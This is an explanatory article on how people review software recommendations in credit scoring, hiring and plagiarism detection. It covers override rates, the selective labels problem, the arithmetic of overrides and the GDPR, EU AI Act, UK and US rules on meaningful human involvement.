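# Human review of algorithmic recommendations in credit scoring, hiring and plagiarism detection

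## What the software produces and what the reviewer decides

In human review of algorithmic recommendations, software assesses a case and a person, the reviewer, then decides it. Banks use this process for many loan applications, employers use it for job applications, and universities use it for essays that a student may have copied or had a chatbot write. The software may produce a score, a rank, a yes or no, or a flag. Each of these is a recommendation that the reviewer should weigh along with whatever else is on file.

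The practice is oldest in lending. *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review* (Collins, Harvey and Nigro) dates statistical credit scoring to the late 1950s. Lenders adopted it widely in the 1990s as electronic credit records grew. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a 2021 survey of American, British and German employers in which 94 per cent used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates. Universities have long compared essays with databases of other texts. Turnitin, which sells them the software, added a detector of AI-written text in April 2023.

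### A loan application

Suppose someone asks a bank for an unsecured loan of a few thousand dollars. The bank pulls a credit report, adds details from the application form and runs both through a scorecard. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter with text dating from March 2007 in the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual for bank examiners, explains how lenders build a scorecard. The developer takes a sample of past accounts, normally at least 1,000 that went well and 1,000 that went badly, and looks for characteristics that separate the two groups, such as payment record, current debts and time in the job. Each answer earns points, which add up to a score. The score ranks applicants by risk but does not by itself give their probability of default, which the bank has to work out from its own records.

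The bank sets a cut-off score at which the recommendation changes from "refuse" to "lend". Managers choose it by weighing the revenue from approving more people against the extra losses. Some banks use a band of scores instead of a single cut-off and refer applicants within the band to a member of staff. Others combine two scores, each with its own cut-off, which leaves the recommendation unclear for people who pass one and fail the other.

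According to *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, lenders try to sort loan applications into four results: auto-approve, auto-decline, recommended approve and recommended decline. Staff generally see only the recommended approvals and declines. Most decisions on unsecured loans are automatic, which managers prefer because staff time costs money. Loans secured on a car or a house usually get some manual review because somebody has to consider the collateral.

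Suppose an applicant scores just under the cut-off, so the software recommends declining the loan. The loan officer sees the score and the applicant's credit report, income and debts. If the applicant applied directly rather than through a car dealer or broker, the officer may also have talked to them and learned that they missed payments because of a hospital stay. Lenders use the term "soft information" for what a reviewer learns from conversation or context that isn't in the model's data. The officer can approve or refuse the loan within the bank's written criteria, but can't change the score or the cut-off.

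An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. Lenders distinguish a low-side override, which approves someone below the cut-off, from a high-side override, which refuses someone at or above it. The OCC calculates the high-side rate as a share of applicants who reach the cut-off, and the low-side rate as a share of those who fall below it. If 600 of 1,000 applicants reach the cut-off and staff refuse 30 of them, the high-side rate is 30/600, or 5 per cent. If staff approve 20 of the other 400, the low-side rate is 20/400, also 5 per cent.

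A bank's decisions can differ substantially from those its scores alone would produce. Collins and colleagues analysed 2,266 applications for unsecured home-improvement loans, all from 1996, at a regional lender that used both its own custom score and a credit bureau's score. The bank refused 41.7 per cent of them. The researchers worked out whom it would have refused on either score alone, using cut-offs (191 on the custom score, 651 on the bureau score) that kept the overall refusal rate the same. Relying on either score alone would have changed who was refused. In the bank's real decisions, the refusal rate for low- and moderate-income applicants was 23.5 percentage points higher than for richer ones. Using the bureau score alone would have cut that gap to 11.4 points, while using the custom score alone would have widened it to more than 30.

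The bank also turned down about 23 per cent of the 444 applicants with custom scores between 195 and 210, above the 191 cutoff. Some of these refusals may not be high-side overrides in the strict sense, because the researchers reconstructed the cutoff and the bank also used the bureau score. Still, the bank refused these applicants for some reason other than their custom scores. The study has no repayment records, so it cannot show whether those decisions were good.

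Repayment records reveal only some of a loan officer's mistakes. The bank finds out when an officer approves a loan and the borrower stops paying, but not when an officer refuses someone who would have paid every instalment.

### A job application

A job application usually goes into an applicant tracking system, software that stores the file, splits the CV into fields such as employer, dates and degree, and lets a recruiter filter applicants by those fields. Li and colleagues explain that a growing number of vendors also sell models that predict from past hiring and performance data how well a candidate would suit the role. Employers mostly use these models at the start, to choose whom to interview from what may be thousands of applicants, and software rarely makes the final hiring decision.

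*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records from one such vendor, pymetrics, covering about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed, and the system does not read their CVs. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. Each applicant then gets a score between 0 and 1, and the system outputs "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend" for scores below it.

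The employer's choices determine what the recruiter sees. Some clients get a red, yellow or green marker inside their tracking system, and others get five tiers. On average, 41.8 per cent of applications were marked "do not recommend". Positions drew 2,404 applications on average, which implies roughly a thousand applications per position with that mark. Bommasani and colleagues count these applicants as rejected because no hiring team could read that many files by hand. They infer this from the number of applications, since their data contain the recommendations but not what employers did next. The inference is weaker for jobs with fewer applicants, and they cite earlier work in which candidates ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist between 18 and 31 per cent of the time.

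The recruiter typically starts from a shortlist. She can remove people from it, and she may be able to open the files of candidates who were left off, but nothing prompts her to. Recruiters also spend little time on each CV. Li and colleagues cite a study of hiring for software engineers in which the median was 31 seconds.

If the reviewer brings forward an unsuitable candidate, the employer may find out at the interview or during the first year in the job. When a good candidate below the cutoff takes a job elsewhere, the employer doesn't learn that it missed someone suitable.

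### A student's essay

Turnitin can give an essay two scores. The similarity index is the percentage of the text that matches passages in a database of other texts. The AI-writing score is a classifier's estimate of how much of the text a language model produced, based on how predictable the language is. *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, a University of Melbourne guidance page for staff, explains what markers should do with the AI-writing score.

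The marker sees a percentage and the essay with the passages behind that score highlighted, but the student sees neither. The university suggests using the tool only on texts longer than 300 words, concentrating on scores of 20 per cent or more, and allowing for students or subjects with a formulaic style, where false positives (undeserved flags) are more likely. A high score alone is not grounds for an allegation. The marker must also find other evidence, such as references to works that do not exist, a sudden change from the student's earlier writing, odd file metadata, or a leftover "regenerate text" in the middle of a page. The marker may also ask for drafts and notes, or ask the student to explain the essay, as long as the conversation is not accusatory.

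After that the route varies, and at Melbourne it varies by faculty. Commonly, the marker passes the file to an academic integrity officer, who decides whether to bring an allegation. A panel then hears the student and decides the case, and the student can appeal. An essay may therefore have four sets of reviewers, while a loan application has one. Any of them can drop the case, but they all work from the same percentage and can't change it, so the later stages protect the student only if the reviewers examine the other evidence for themselves.

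Mistakes are harder to find in plagiarism detection than in lending, because no later event corresponds to a default. A confession settles the matter, and dated drafts may clear the student. Without such evidence, a panel's finding remains an opinion about how the student wrote the essay. Reviewers may never look at an essay that the software didn't flag. To estimate its detector's false positive rate, Turnitin ran it on 800,000 papers that students had submitted before 2019 and assumed that people had written all of them. The University of Melbourne reports that the detector wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent. Turnitin's method doesn't work for essays submitted now, because human authorship can no longer be assumed.

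### Selective labels

In lending and hiring, the decision determines whether anybody learns if it was right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a label being the recorded outcome of a case. Lakkaraju and colleagues described it in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant would have come back for the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives examples from lending and hiring. A lender doesn't learn whether an applicant it refused would have defaulted, and a firm doesn't learn how a candidate it didn't hire would have performed.

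A bank's records don't show which refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of the 600 default. Its records show 30 mistakes in 600 decisions, or 5 per cent. If 200 of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, the bank has made 230 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. Its records would be the same if 50 or 350 of the refused applicants would have repaid.

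The gap affects what anyone can know about the software as well as about the reviewer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites two studies of lending algorithms to argue that a test on approved applicants misrepresents both accuracy and fairness across everyone who applied. Applicants are refused for reasons, so those refused are not a random sample, and when a person made the decision, some of the reasons may never have entered the data. D’Amour (2025) makes the more general point in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it would improve on.

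To make up for the missing data on refused applicants, lenders use reject inference, which means guessing how those applicants would have behaved. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) lists the usual methods, which include giving extra weight to some approved cases and extrapolating from approved applicants to refused ones. Each method relies on an assumption about people whose repayment nobody observed. A bank could test that assumption directly by lending to some applicants it would otherwise refuse and seeing who repays. The FDIC regards that as too expensive, and possibly harmful, if the only purpose is to improve a model.

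Li and colleagues met the same hole in data from a Fortune 500 firm, which had hiring outcomes only for the applicants it interviewed. They tried three ways across it:

- They compared candidates within the interviewed group alone.
- They estimated outcomes for the others from interviewed applicants with similar CVs. This is more defensible there than in most places, since the firm's screeners had seen little beyond the CV themselves.
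- They exploited the fact that the firm assigned applicants to screeners at random. A lenient screener lets through people whom a strict one would have stopped, and what becomes of those people is evidence about the borderline cases.

The random assignment is the cleverest of these, but it gives no information about an applicant whom every screener would have rejected.

Overrides also provide some evidence, but only when the officer approves the loan. If a loan officer approves someone below the cut-off, the bank eventually sees whether that borrower pays, so it can check whether its staff are too generous with applicants the software would refuse. It has no comparable check on whether they are too harsh with applicants the software would accept, because it has no repayments to observe when an officer refuses them.

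### Following and overriding

Adherence is the share of decisions that agree with the recommendation. A recruiter who follows the software's recommendation in 90 of 100 cases has an adherence of 90 per cent. That may be too high, too low or about right, depending on how good the software is and which 10 recommendations she rejected.

Automation bias means following a recommendation when the available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a marker reports a student over a similarity index of 60 per cent, although the highlighted passages are all properly referenced quotations. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a recommendation because a machine made it, even when following it would give better results. A credit analyst might see the scorecard approve one bad loan and go back to his own judgement, which has a worse record. Selective adherence means following recommendations that agree with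 one's prior view and overriding those that do not. A hiring manager who distrusts career changers, for instance, accepts every low rank the software gives them and overrides every high one.

The hiring manager and a colleague who overrides the software only when she finds that it has misread a CV might both have an adherence of 80 per cent. To tell them apart, an observer needs to know which recommendations were wrong, and selective labels hide much of this information.

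### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose for a moment that somebody does know. The software gives a yes-or-no recommendation in 1,000 cases and is right in 850. A reviewer overrides 100 and lets the other 900 stand. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces a right decision, and overriding a right one always produces an error. If 40 of the overrides fix an error and 60 create one, the number of right decisions is

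850 + 40 − 60 = 830.

The reviewer has made things worse by 20 cases, though she is far from clueless. Had she picked the 100 at random, about 15 would have fallen on wrong recommendations, the same proportion as in the whole pile, and 85 on right ones:

850 + 15 − 85 = 780.

She found errors at 2.7 times the rate of chance, and the outcome would still have been better had she left every recommendation alone.

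If a reviewer makes *n* overrides and *k* of them fix an error, the number of right decisions changes by *k* − (*n* − *k*), or 2*k* − *n*. Overrides therefore help only when more than half of them fall on wrong recommendations. The software here is wrong 15 per cent of the time, so the reviewer's overrides must fall on errors at more than 50/15, or about 3.3, times the rate expected by chance. This threshold rises as the software gets more accurate, from 1.25 times chance at an error rate of 40 per cent to 10 times at 5 per cent.

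The relevant error rate is the software's error rate among the cases the reviewer sees. If a bank refers only applicants who score near its cut-off, the software is presumably wrong about them more often than it is overall, because the score is least decisive there. The threshold is still one half, but a reviewer needs less skill to reach it. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist can reverse wrong acceptances, but not the wrong rejections among the 150 errors, however good her judgement.

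All of this treats every error as equally serious, which is seldom true in these kinds of work. A lender usually loses more on a borrower who defaults than it earns on one who repays. If the loss is five times the gain, low-side overrides make money only when more than five in six of those borrowers repay. With a flagged essay, wrongly upholding the flag may be the worse error. If a university considers a false finding of misconduct ten times as bad as a missed one, dismissing flags does more good than harm when more than one in eleven of the dismissed flags was wrong. Both ratios are invented. A bank can estimate its own from its accounts, but a university has to decide how much worse it is to punish an innocent student than to miss a guilty one.

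## The case for keeping a person in the decision, and what the law requires

If every error counts the same, a reviewer whose overrides are wrong more often than right does harm, and a bank with an accurate scorecard may do best to follow it without overrides. People can accept this and still want a human to decide. Some expect a good reviewer's overrides to be right more often than wrong, because she can learn facts that the model lacks. Others think a refused borrower or an accused student is owed something beyond an accurate decision. Legislators in Europe and parts of the United States have written versions of both claims into law, but their rules differ considerably in what they require of the reviewer.

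### What a person can add

A scorecard gives two applicants the same points for the same missed payments, even if one was in hospital and the other was careless. A loan officer can find out why each applicant missed them. A recruiter can see that the software has listed someone's current job under "education", and a marker can open a student's dated drafts. Each then has relevant evidence that the model lacked, which is the best reason to expect their overrides to be right more than half the time. This is still only an expectation, because the hospital story may be untrue, or it may be true and still be a sign that the borrower will struggle to repay.

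Another argument for human review rests on what Reuben Binns calls individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022), he argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. Software that learns from past cases can't, because it works by generalising from them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained that scoring assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that the group's past behaviour predicts theirs. More data makes the group narrower, but the score still describes how similar people repaid. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, makes a similar objection to predictive algorithms in courtrooms, arguing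 that their authority comes from facts about populations, while the law has traditionally relied on a careful evaluation of the individual.

People generalise too. A loan officer who accepts the hospital explanation presumably believes that people who fall behind through illness usually catch up when they recover. She drew that belief from other cases, probably far fewer than the scorecard's developer used. If individual justice ruled out all generalisation, no reviewer could provide it.

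A weaker version of the idea still holds despite this reply. A model's developer decides in advance which facts the model can use, whereas a reviewer can consider a fact that nobody listed and ask whether the usual pattern fits this case. But she has to look for such facts. If she reads only the score and the data behind it, she treats the applicant as a member of a group, just as the software did.

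Defenders of human review also want somebody to give reasons and hear a reply. A reply can correct a mistake, as when a student explains that the highlighted passages come from her own earlier draft. Many people would value the hearing even if it changed nothing, because the panel has to answer the student's account. Software can accept an appeal form and generate reasons, but on this view the reasons given must be the ones that produced the decision. A loan officer does not meet that requirement if he refuses someone because of a low score, then picks "insufficient income" from a menu because the form needs an entry.

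Finally, a person can be held responsible. A bank is answerable for its refusals whether or not a member of staff made them, but a reviewer gives the applicant someone who had the chance to stop a mistake and can explain why she didn't. It is fair to blame her only if she had that chance. If an employer gives a recruiter half a minute per file and discourages overrides, she has little chance to stop mistakes, and her review mostly gives the employer someone to blame.

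The case for human review assumes that the reviewer can find the extra facts, understand the recommendation well enough to doubt it, and change the result. A law that required only a human signature would not ensure that the reviewer could do any of these things.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives examples from two of the three fields discussed here: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the right as a prohibition, so a company can break the rule even if nobody complains.

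There are three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU requires the same minimum safeguards in national laws that authorise automation.

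Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London Councils, points out that human review has two roles. It helps determine whether a decision was solely automated, and an organisation must provide it when the decision was. If a bank's scorecard refuses applicants automatically, the bank needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 and must offer a review to any applicant who asks. Article 22 doesn't apply when a loan officer decides each case with the score in front of her. The applicant then has no right under it to demand a review, on the theory that a person has already reviewed the case.

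A lot depends on the word "solely" in Article 22, which the GDPR doesn't define. Read literally, it would let a bank avoid the article by having a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal. European data protection regulators rejected that reading in guidelines revised in 2018, which ask for oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind courts, but later legal tests of meaningful human involvement follow them closely.

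### When a credit score is itself the decision

The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

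If SCHUFA's account had prevailed, nobody would have been both obliged and able to give OQ an explanation. The agency would have had no duty to explain, because it would not have been treated as making an automated decision. The lender might have had to explain its refusal, but it generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score as the decision. It reasoned that "decision" in the GDPR is broad enough to include the calculation of someone's ability to repay. The calculation was automated, and it affected OQ significantly because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. So where a lender "draws strongly" on a score from a credit agency, producing that score is an automated decision, and the agency must comply with Article 22.

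The Court considered whether the calculation was automated, not whether anyone at the bank had read the file. A loan officer's involvement therefore doesn't protect the agency if she nearly always follows the score, since this is evidence that the bank draws strongly on it. The agency would still be making automated decisions even if the bank followed the score every time because it had tested the score and found it excellent.

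The ruling doesn't specify how often a lender must follow a score for the score to count as an automated decision. The national court found that German banks refused loans in "almost all cases" when the score was low, and it isn't clear what would follow if staff overrode a fifth of those scores. If a bank uses its own scorecard to refuse people automatically, Article 22 applies directly. The ruling also doesn't settle what happens outside credit. Hiring vendors such as pymetrics seem similar to SCHUFA. If an employer in the EU rejected nearly everyone whom a vendor marked "do not recommend", the same reasoning would seem to make the vendor responsible for an automated decision. That reasoning fits a university less well if its markers are required to find other evidence before they allege misconduct, and do so.

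An agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court thought German law might not provide one, because the relevant paragraph regulated the use of scores but not their production. The CJEU added that any national law authorising scoring has to include safeguards and can't set aside the GDPR's general rules on lawful processing.

### What an explanation has to contain

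In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, notes that her credit score was good. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The court responsible for enforcing that judgment then asked the CJEU what the company had to disclose.

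According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that automates a credit assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court suggested telling her to what extent different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might say that it would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access in such cases.

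An explanation of this kind would help a reviewer as much as a customer. Suppose a loan officer learns that two more years at the address would have changed the result, and the customer has in fact lived there for five. She then knows which record to check and why it matters. With only a score, she would have to guess which facts had counted against the customer.

However, the GDPR ties this information to automated decisions. If a loan officer has genuinely decided the case, the applicant's right to it is much less clear, so adding a person could leave her without an explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly deals with this, because its right to an explanation doesn't depend on whether a person took part in the decision. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, someone adversely affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the main elements of the decision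 and the role a high-risk system played.

### The AI Act

The AI Act works more like product safety law. It places duties on the provider that develops a system and on the deployer that uses it, such as a bank or an employer. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute. The system must enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, though experiments are needed to show whether that awareness reduces their reliance.

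Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also tell people when a listed system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Neither article requires someone to review every case. A bank could comply with both by putting one analyst in charge of a system that refuses thousands of applicants, provided the analyst was capable and could intervene. Article 22 of the GDPR would still govern each refusal.

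Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including evaluating people's creditworthiness, other than to detect financial fraud, and filtering job applications or evaluating candidates. According to Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, human involvement doesn't take a system off the list under the European Commission's draft guidelines, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. An employer therefore can't avoid these duties by having a recruiter approve the shortlist, though it might hope to avoid Article 22 that way. The Act exempts some systems that pose little risk, such as those that only prepare for a human assessment, but never systems that profile people, as those that score borrowers or candidates usually do.

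None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in employment, education and credit assessment. That law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026.

It is harder to say whether plagiarism software is on the list. The education entries cover systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes or assess what level of education someone should receive. They also cover systems for monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour by students "during tests". A plagiarism checker looks for prohibited behaviour, but an essay written at home over three weeks isn't a test in the ordinary sense, and "during" suggests software that watches candidates in an exam. The checker doesn't mark the essay either,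 but a finding of plagiarism may reduce the mark to zero, which gives some support to the view that the university uses the checker to evaluate learning outcomes.

The more natural reading is that the list leaves out checks on ordinary coursework but may include the same software when a university uses it on a timed online exam. Even then, the provider of a text-matching tool could argue that the tool only collects passages for a marker to read. That argument is weaker for an AI-writing score, which estimates how the student produced the work. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, lists education among the areas that the Commission's guidelines examine in detail. However, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) can't settle the point because they are a draft issued for consultation.

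### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Unlike the EU text, Article 22A defines a solely automated decision: one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling.

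The new articles also relax the general ban. Article 22B still restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, and those that rely on one particular legal basis for processing. Otherwise an organisation may automate significant decisions if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British bank that automatically refuses someone credit because of her income and payment history therefore no longer has to show that automation was necessary for the contract, while a bank in the EU still needs one of the three exceptions.

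Article 22D lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, whether certain kinds of case have meaningful human involvement. A government could use this power to declare whether a recruiter's approval of a ranked shortlist counts as meaningful involvement.

The same section of the Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", so an override button that nobody presses would be enough to avoid that label. For everyone else, Parliament required meaningful human involvement, which supports the view that a bank or employer needs a reviewer who uses that opportunity.

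That is how the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, reads the law. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, it asks for a reviewer who:

- assesses the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- has the discretion and authority to alter it;
- has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
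- takes into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case. If a lender sends one in 20 of its automatic refusals to a loan officer as a quality check, at most that one has meaningful human involvement, and the other 19 are solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The ICO gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee as repeatedly late. If an HR manager reviews the records and then decides to issue a warning, her involvement is meaningful. The review must come before the employer applies the decision, while she can still change it, and the employer should keep a record of what she did.

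The ICO uses the term "human intervention" for a review that someone requests after an automated decision. Its *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) asks for a reviewer with much the same authority and training, who must also consider any new evidence the person provides. The organisation must respond within one month, or three if the request is complex. The ICO also wants organisations to track the results, since frequent changes to contested decisions may indicate a fault in the software. This record would omit applicants who were wrongly refused but did not contest the decision.

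This guidance was not final as of November 2026. The ICO published the drafts on 31 March and closed its consultation on 29 May. It will withdraw the previous version only when the new one is finished, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO expected to finish in the summer, but a Society for Computers & Law round-up of the ICO's November report on advertising still called the guidance on automated decisions forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect until 2027. Until then, the criteria are a regulator's proposed reading of the phrase "meaningful human involvement" in Article 22A. Practice falls short of these criteria. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement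 meaningful human involvement inconsistently, and Tech Times' *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026) reports the ICO's finding that many employers don't realise they are automating decisions.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Its credit law entitles applicants to reasons for a refusal, but not to human review. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

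The official commentary on Regulation B also covers lenders that combine a score with human judgement. If the score led to the refusal, the lender's reasons must come from the factors in the scorecard. If the applicant passed the score but a loan officer refused her, which is called a high-side override, the reasons must come from what the officer considered. But a lender that lets software make every decision complies with the law as long as its reasons are accurate and specific. The law therefore gives applicants the explanation that defenders of human review want, but doesn't require anyone to hear their reply.

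New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that employers use to choose candidates for jobs or promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before use, publish a summary and notify candidates. It doesn't have to provide a human reviewer. In fact, having one may release it from all three duties, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules limit this phrase to three situations:

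- the employer relies on the tool's output alone;
- it gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- it uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

If an employer tells its recruiters to give a candidate's score the same weight as their own reading of the CV, the tool falls outside the law, even if the recruiters agree with it 98 times in 100. The employer itself judges whether the law covers its process, and a rejected candidate has no easy way to check that judgement.

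California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology set a stricter test for the person involved. They apply when a business uses the technology to replace or substantially replace human judgement in significant decisions. They do not apply if the person deciding knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A business covered by the regulations must notify people in advance, explain the logic on request and, in general, let them opt out. It can withhold the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

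These regulations cover decisions about loans, jobs, and suspension or expulsion from education, but California's privacy act limits their reach. The act exempts personal information that is subject to the federal financial privacy law, which includes much of the information banks hold. It also generally applies only to for-profit businesses, so it doesn't cover public universities or most private ones.

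California's SB 947 covers software used in discipline and dismissal, so it doesn't help rejected job applicants. Colorado's AI act of 2024 would have let people appeal an adverse decision about a loan, a job or a place in education, with human review where technically feasible. Its 2026 replacement, SB 26-189, also provides for human review after an adverse decision. Applicants who suspect bias can also sue under ordinary discrimination law, as the plaintiffs in Mobley v. Workday are doing against a maker of hiring software.

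### What makes a review meaningful

The ICO's draft, the AI Act and California's regulations describe a competent reviewer in the most detail. Only the ICO and California use their descriptions to decide whether a particular decision was automated. The AI Act describes the people who oversee a system in general.

| Condition | ICO draft | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | California regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
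| Information | The data and factors behind the decision | Output that the overseer can interpret, and the system's limits | The output and any other relevant information |
| Competence | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Necessary competence and training | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Authority | Can alter the decision | Can disregard, override or reverse the output | Can make or change the decision |
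| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but necessary support | No minimum |
| Review before the decision takes effect | Required in every case | Oversight while the system is in use, not necessarily of every case | Follows from the requirement that the person make the decision |

The reviewer's authority is the least disputed requirement. All three require a reviewer who can depart from the recommendation, though an employer can grant that power on paper and still discourage reviewers from using it.

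California and the ICO disagree more about competence. In California, a loan officer could know enough to interpret and use the score if she knows that the cut-off is 191 and that an applicant on 188 is barely different from one on 194. The ICO wants her to understand the system's logic as well, which she can't do if an outside agency treats the factors and weights as trade secrets. More training won't help then, and the bank would have to get the information from the agency.

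None of the three specifies how long a review should take. Tech Times reports that the ICO considers software to be making the decision if a hiring manager sees only the shortlist and lacks the time, information or authority to override it. The ICO has not said how much time would be enough. At the median of 31 seconds per CV that Li and colleagues cite, one recruiter would need almost 21 hours to read the 2,404 applications for an average pymetrics position. An employer could spare those hours for some jobs, but it is doubtful whether half a minute is long enough to discover a fact the model lacks.

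The timing of human review matters more in hiring and plagiarism cases than in lending. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can often correct the mistake by granting it a month later, but an employer that wrongly rejects an applicant may have filled the job by then. A university can clear a student on appeal, but it can't give back a term she spent suspended. For job applicants and students, a right to human intervention after the decision is therefore worth much less than a review beforehand. A later review does have the advantage that the person affected knows the result and can say what is wrong with it.

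The laws also create different incentives. Under Article 22, the British articles, the California regulations and Local Law 144, an organisation that can show sufficient human involvement avoids some or all of its duties, so it has a reason to overstate the reviewer's role. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* reports the ICO's warning that some human involvement doesn't necessarily take a decision outside the rules. The AI Act creates no comparable incentive, since adding a reviewer doesn't change the system's classification.

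A regulator can't detect rubber-stamping from adherence alone, because a careful reviewer of very accurate software would also agree with it nearly all the time. In earlier guidance, which Data Protection Report summarised, the ICO looked for reviewers who both routinely agree with the software and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. That makes the case record important. A reviewer can type "Reviewed and approved" in any file without assessing the case, but if a loan officer writes that she called the employer and confirmed a salary higher than the one on the credit file, someone else can check whether she did.

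## The case for limiting reviewers' discretion

Those who want to limit reviewers' discretion suspect that reviewers who override a score are mostly reweighing facts it already takes into account, and doing so less consistently than the software. Few people would object to an override based on new information, such as a higher salary that a loan officer confirmed by phoning the employer, but supporters of limits doubt that most overrides are of this kind. They think that once an organisation has checked a score against the outcomes of real cases, its staff should rarely depart from it.

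### Clinical and statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the argument famous in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert, not necessarily a doctor, reads the evidence and combines it in their head, while in statistical prediction a formula combines the evidence in the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the experts.

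Meehl also discussed an objection from the psychologist Gordon Allport that resembles the argument from individual justice. Allport had written that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this particular delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. A defender of scores can reply that a lender deciding thousands of cases will make the fewest mistakes by following the frequencies when it knows nothing else about an applicant. To do better, a reviewer needs a further fact about the applicant, not just a general doubt about statistics.

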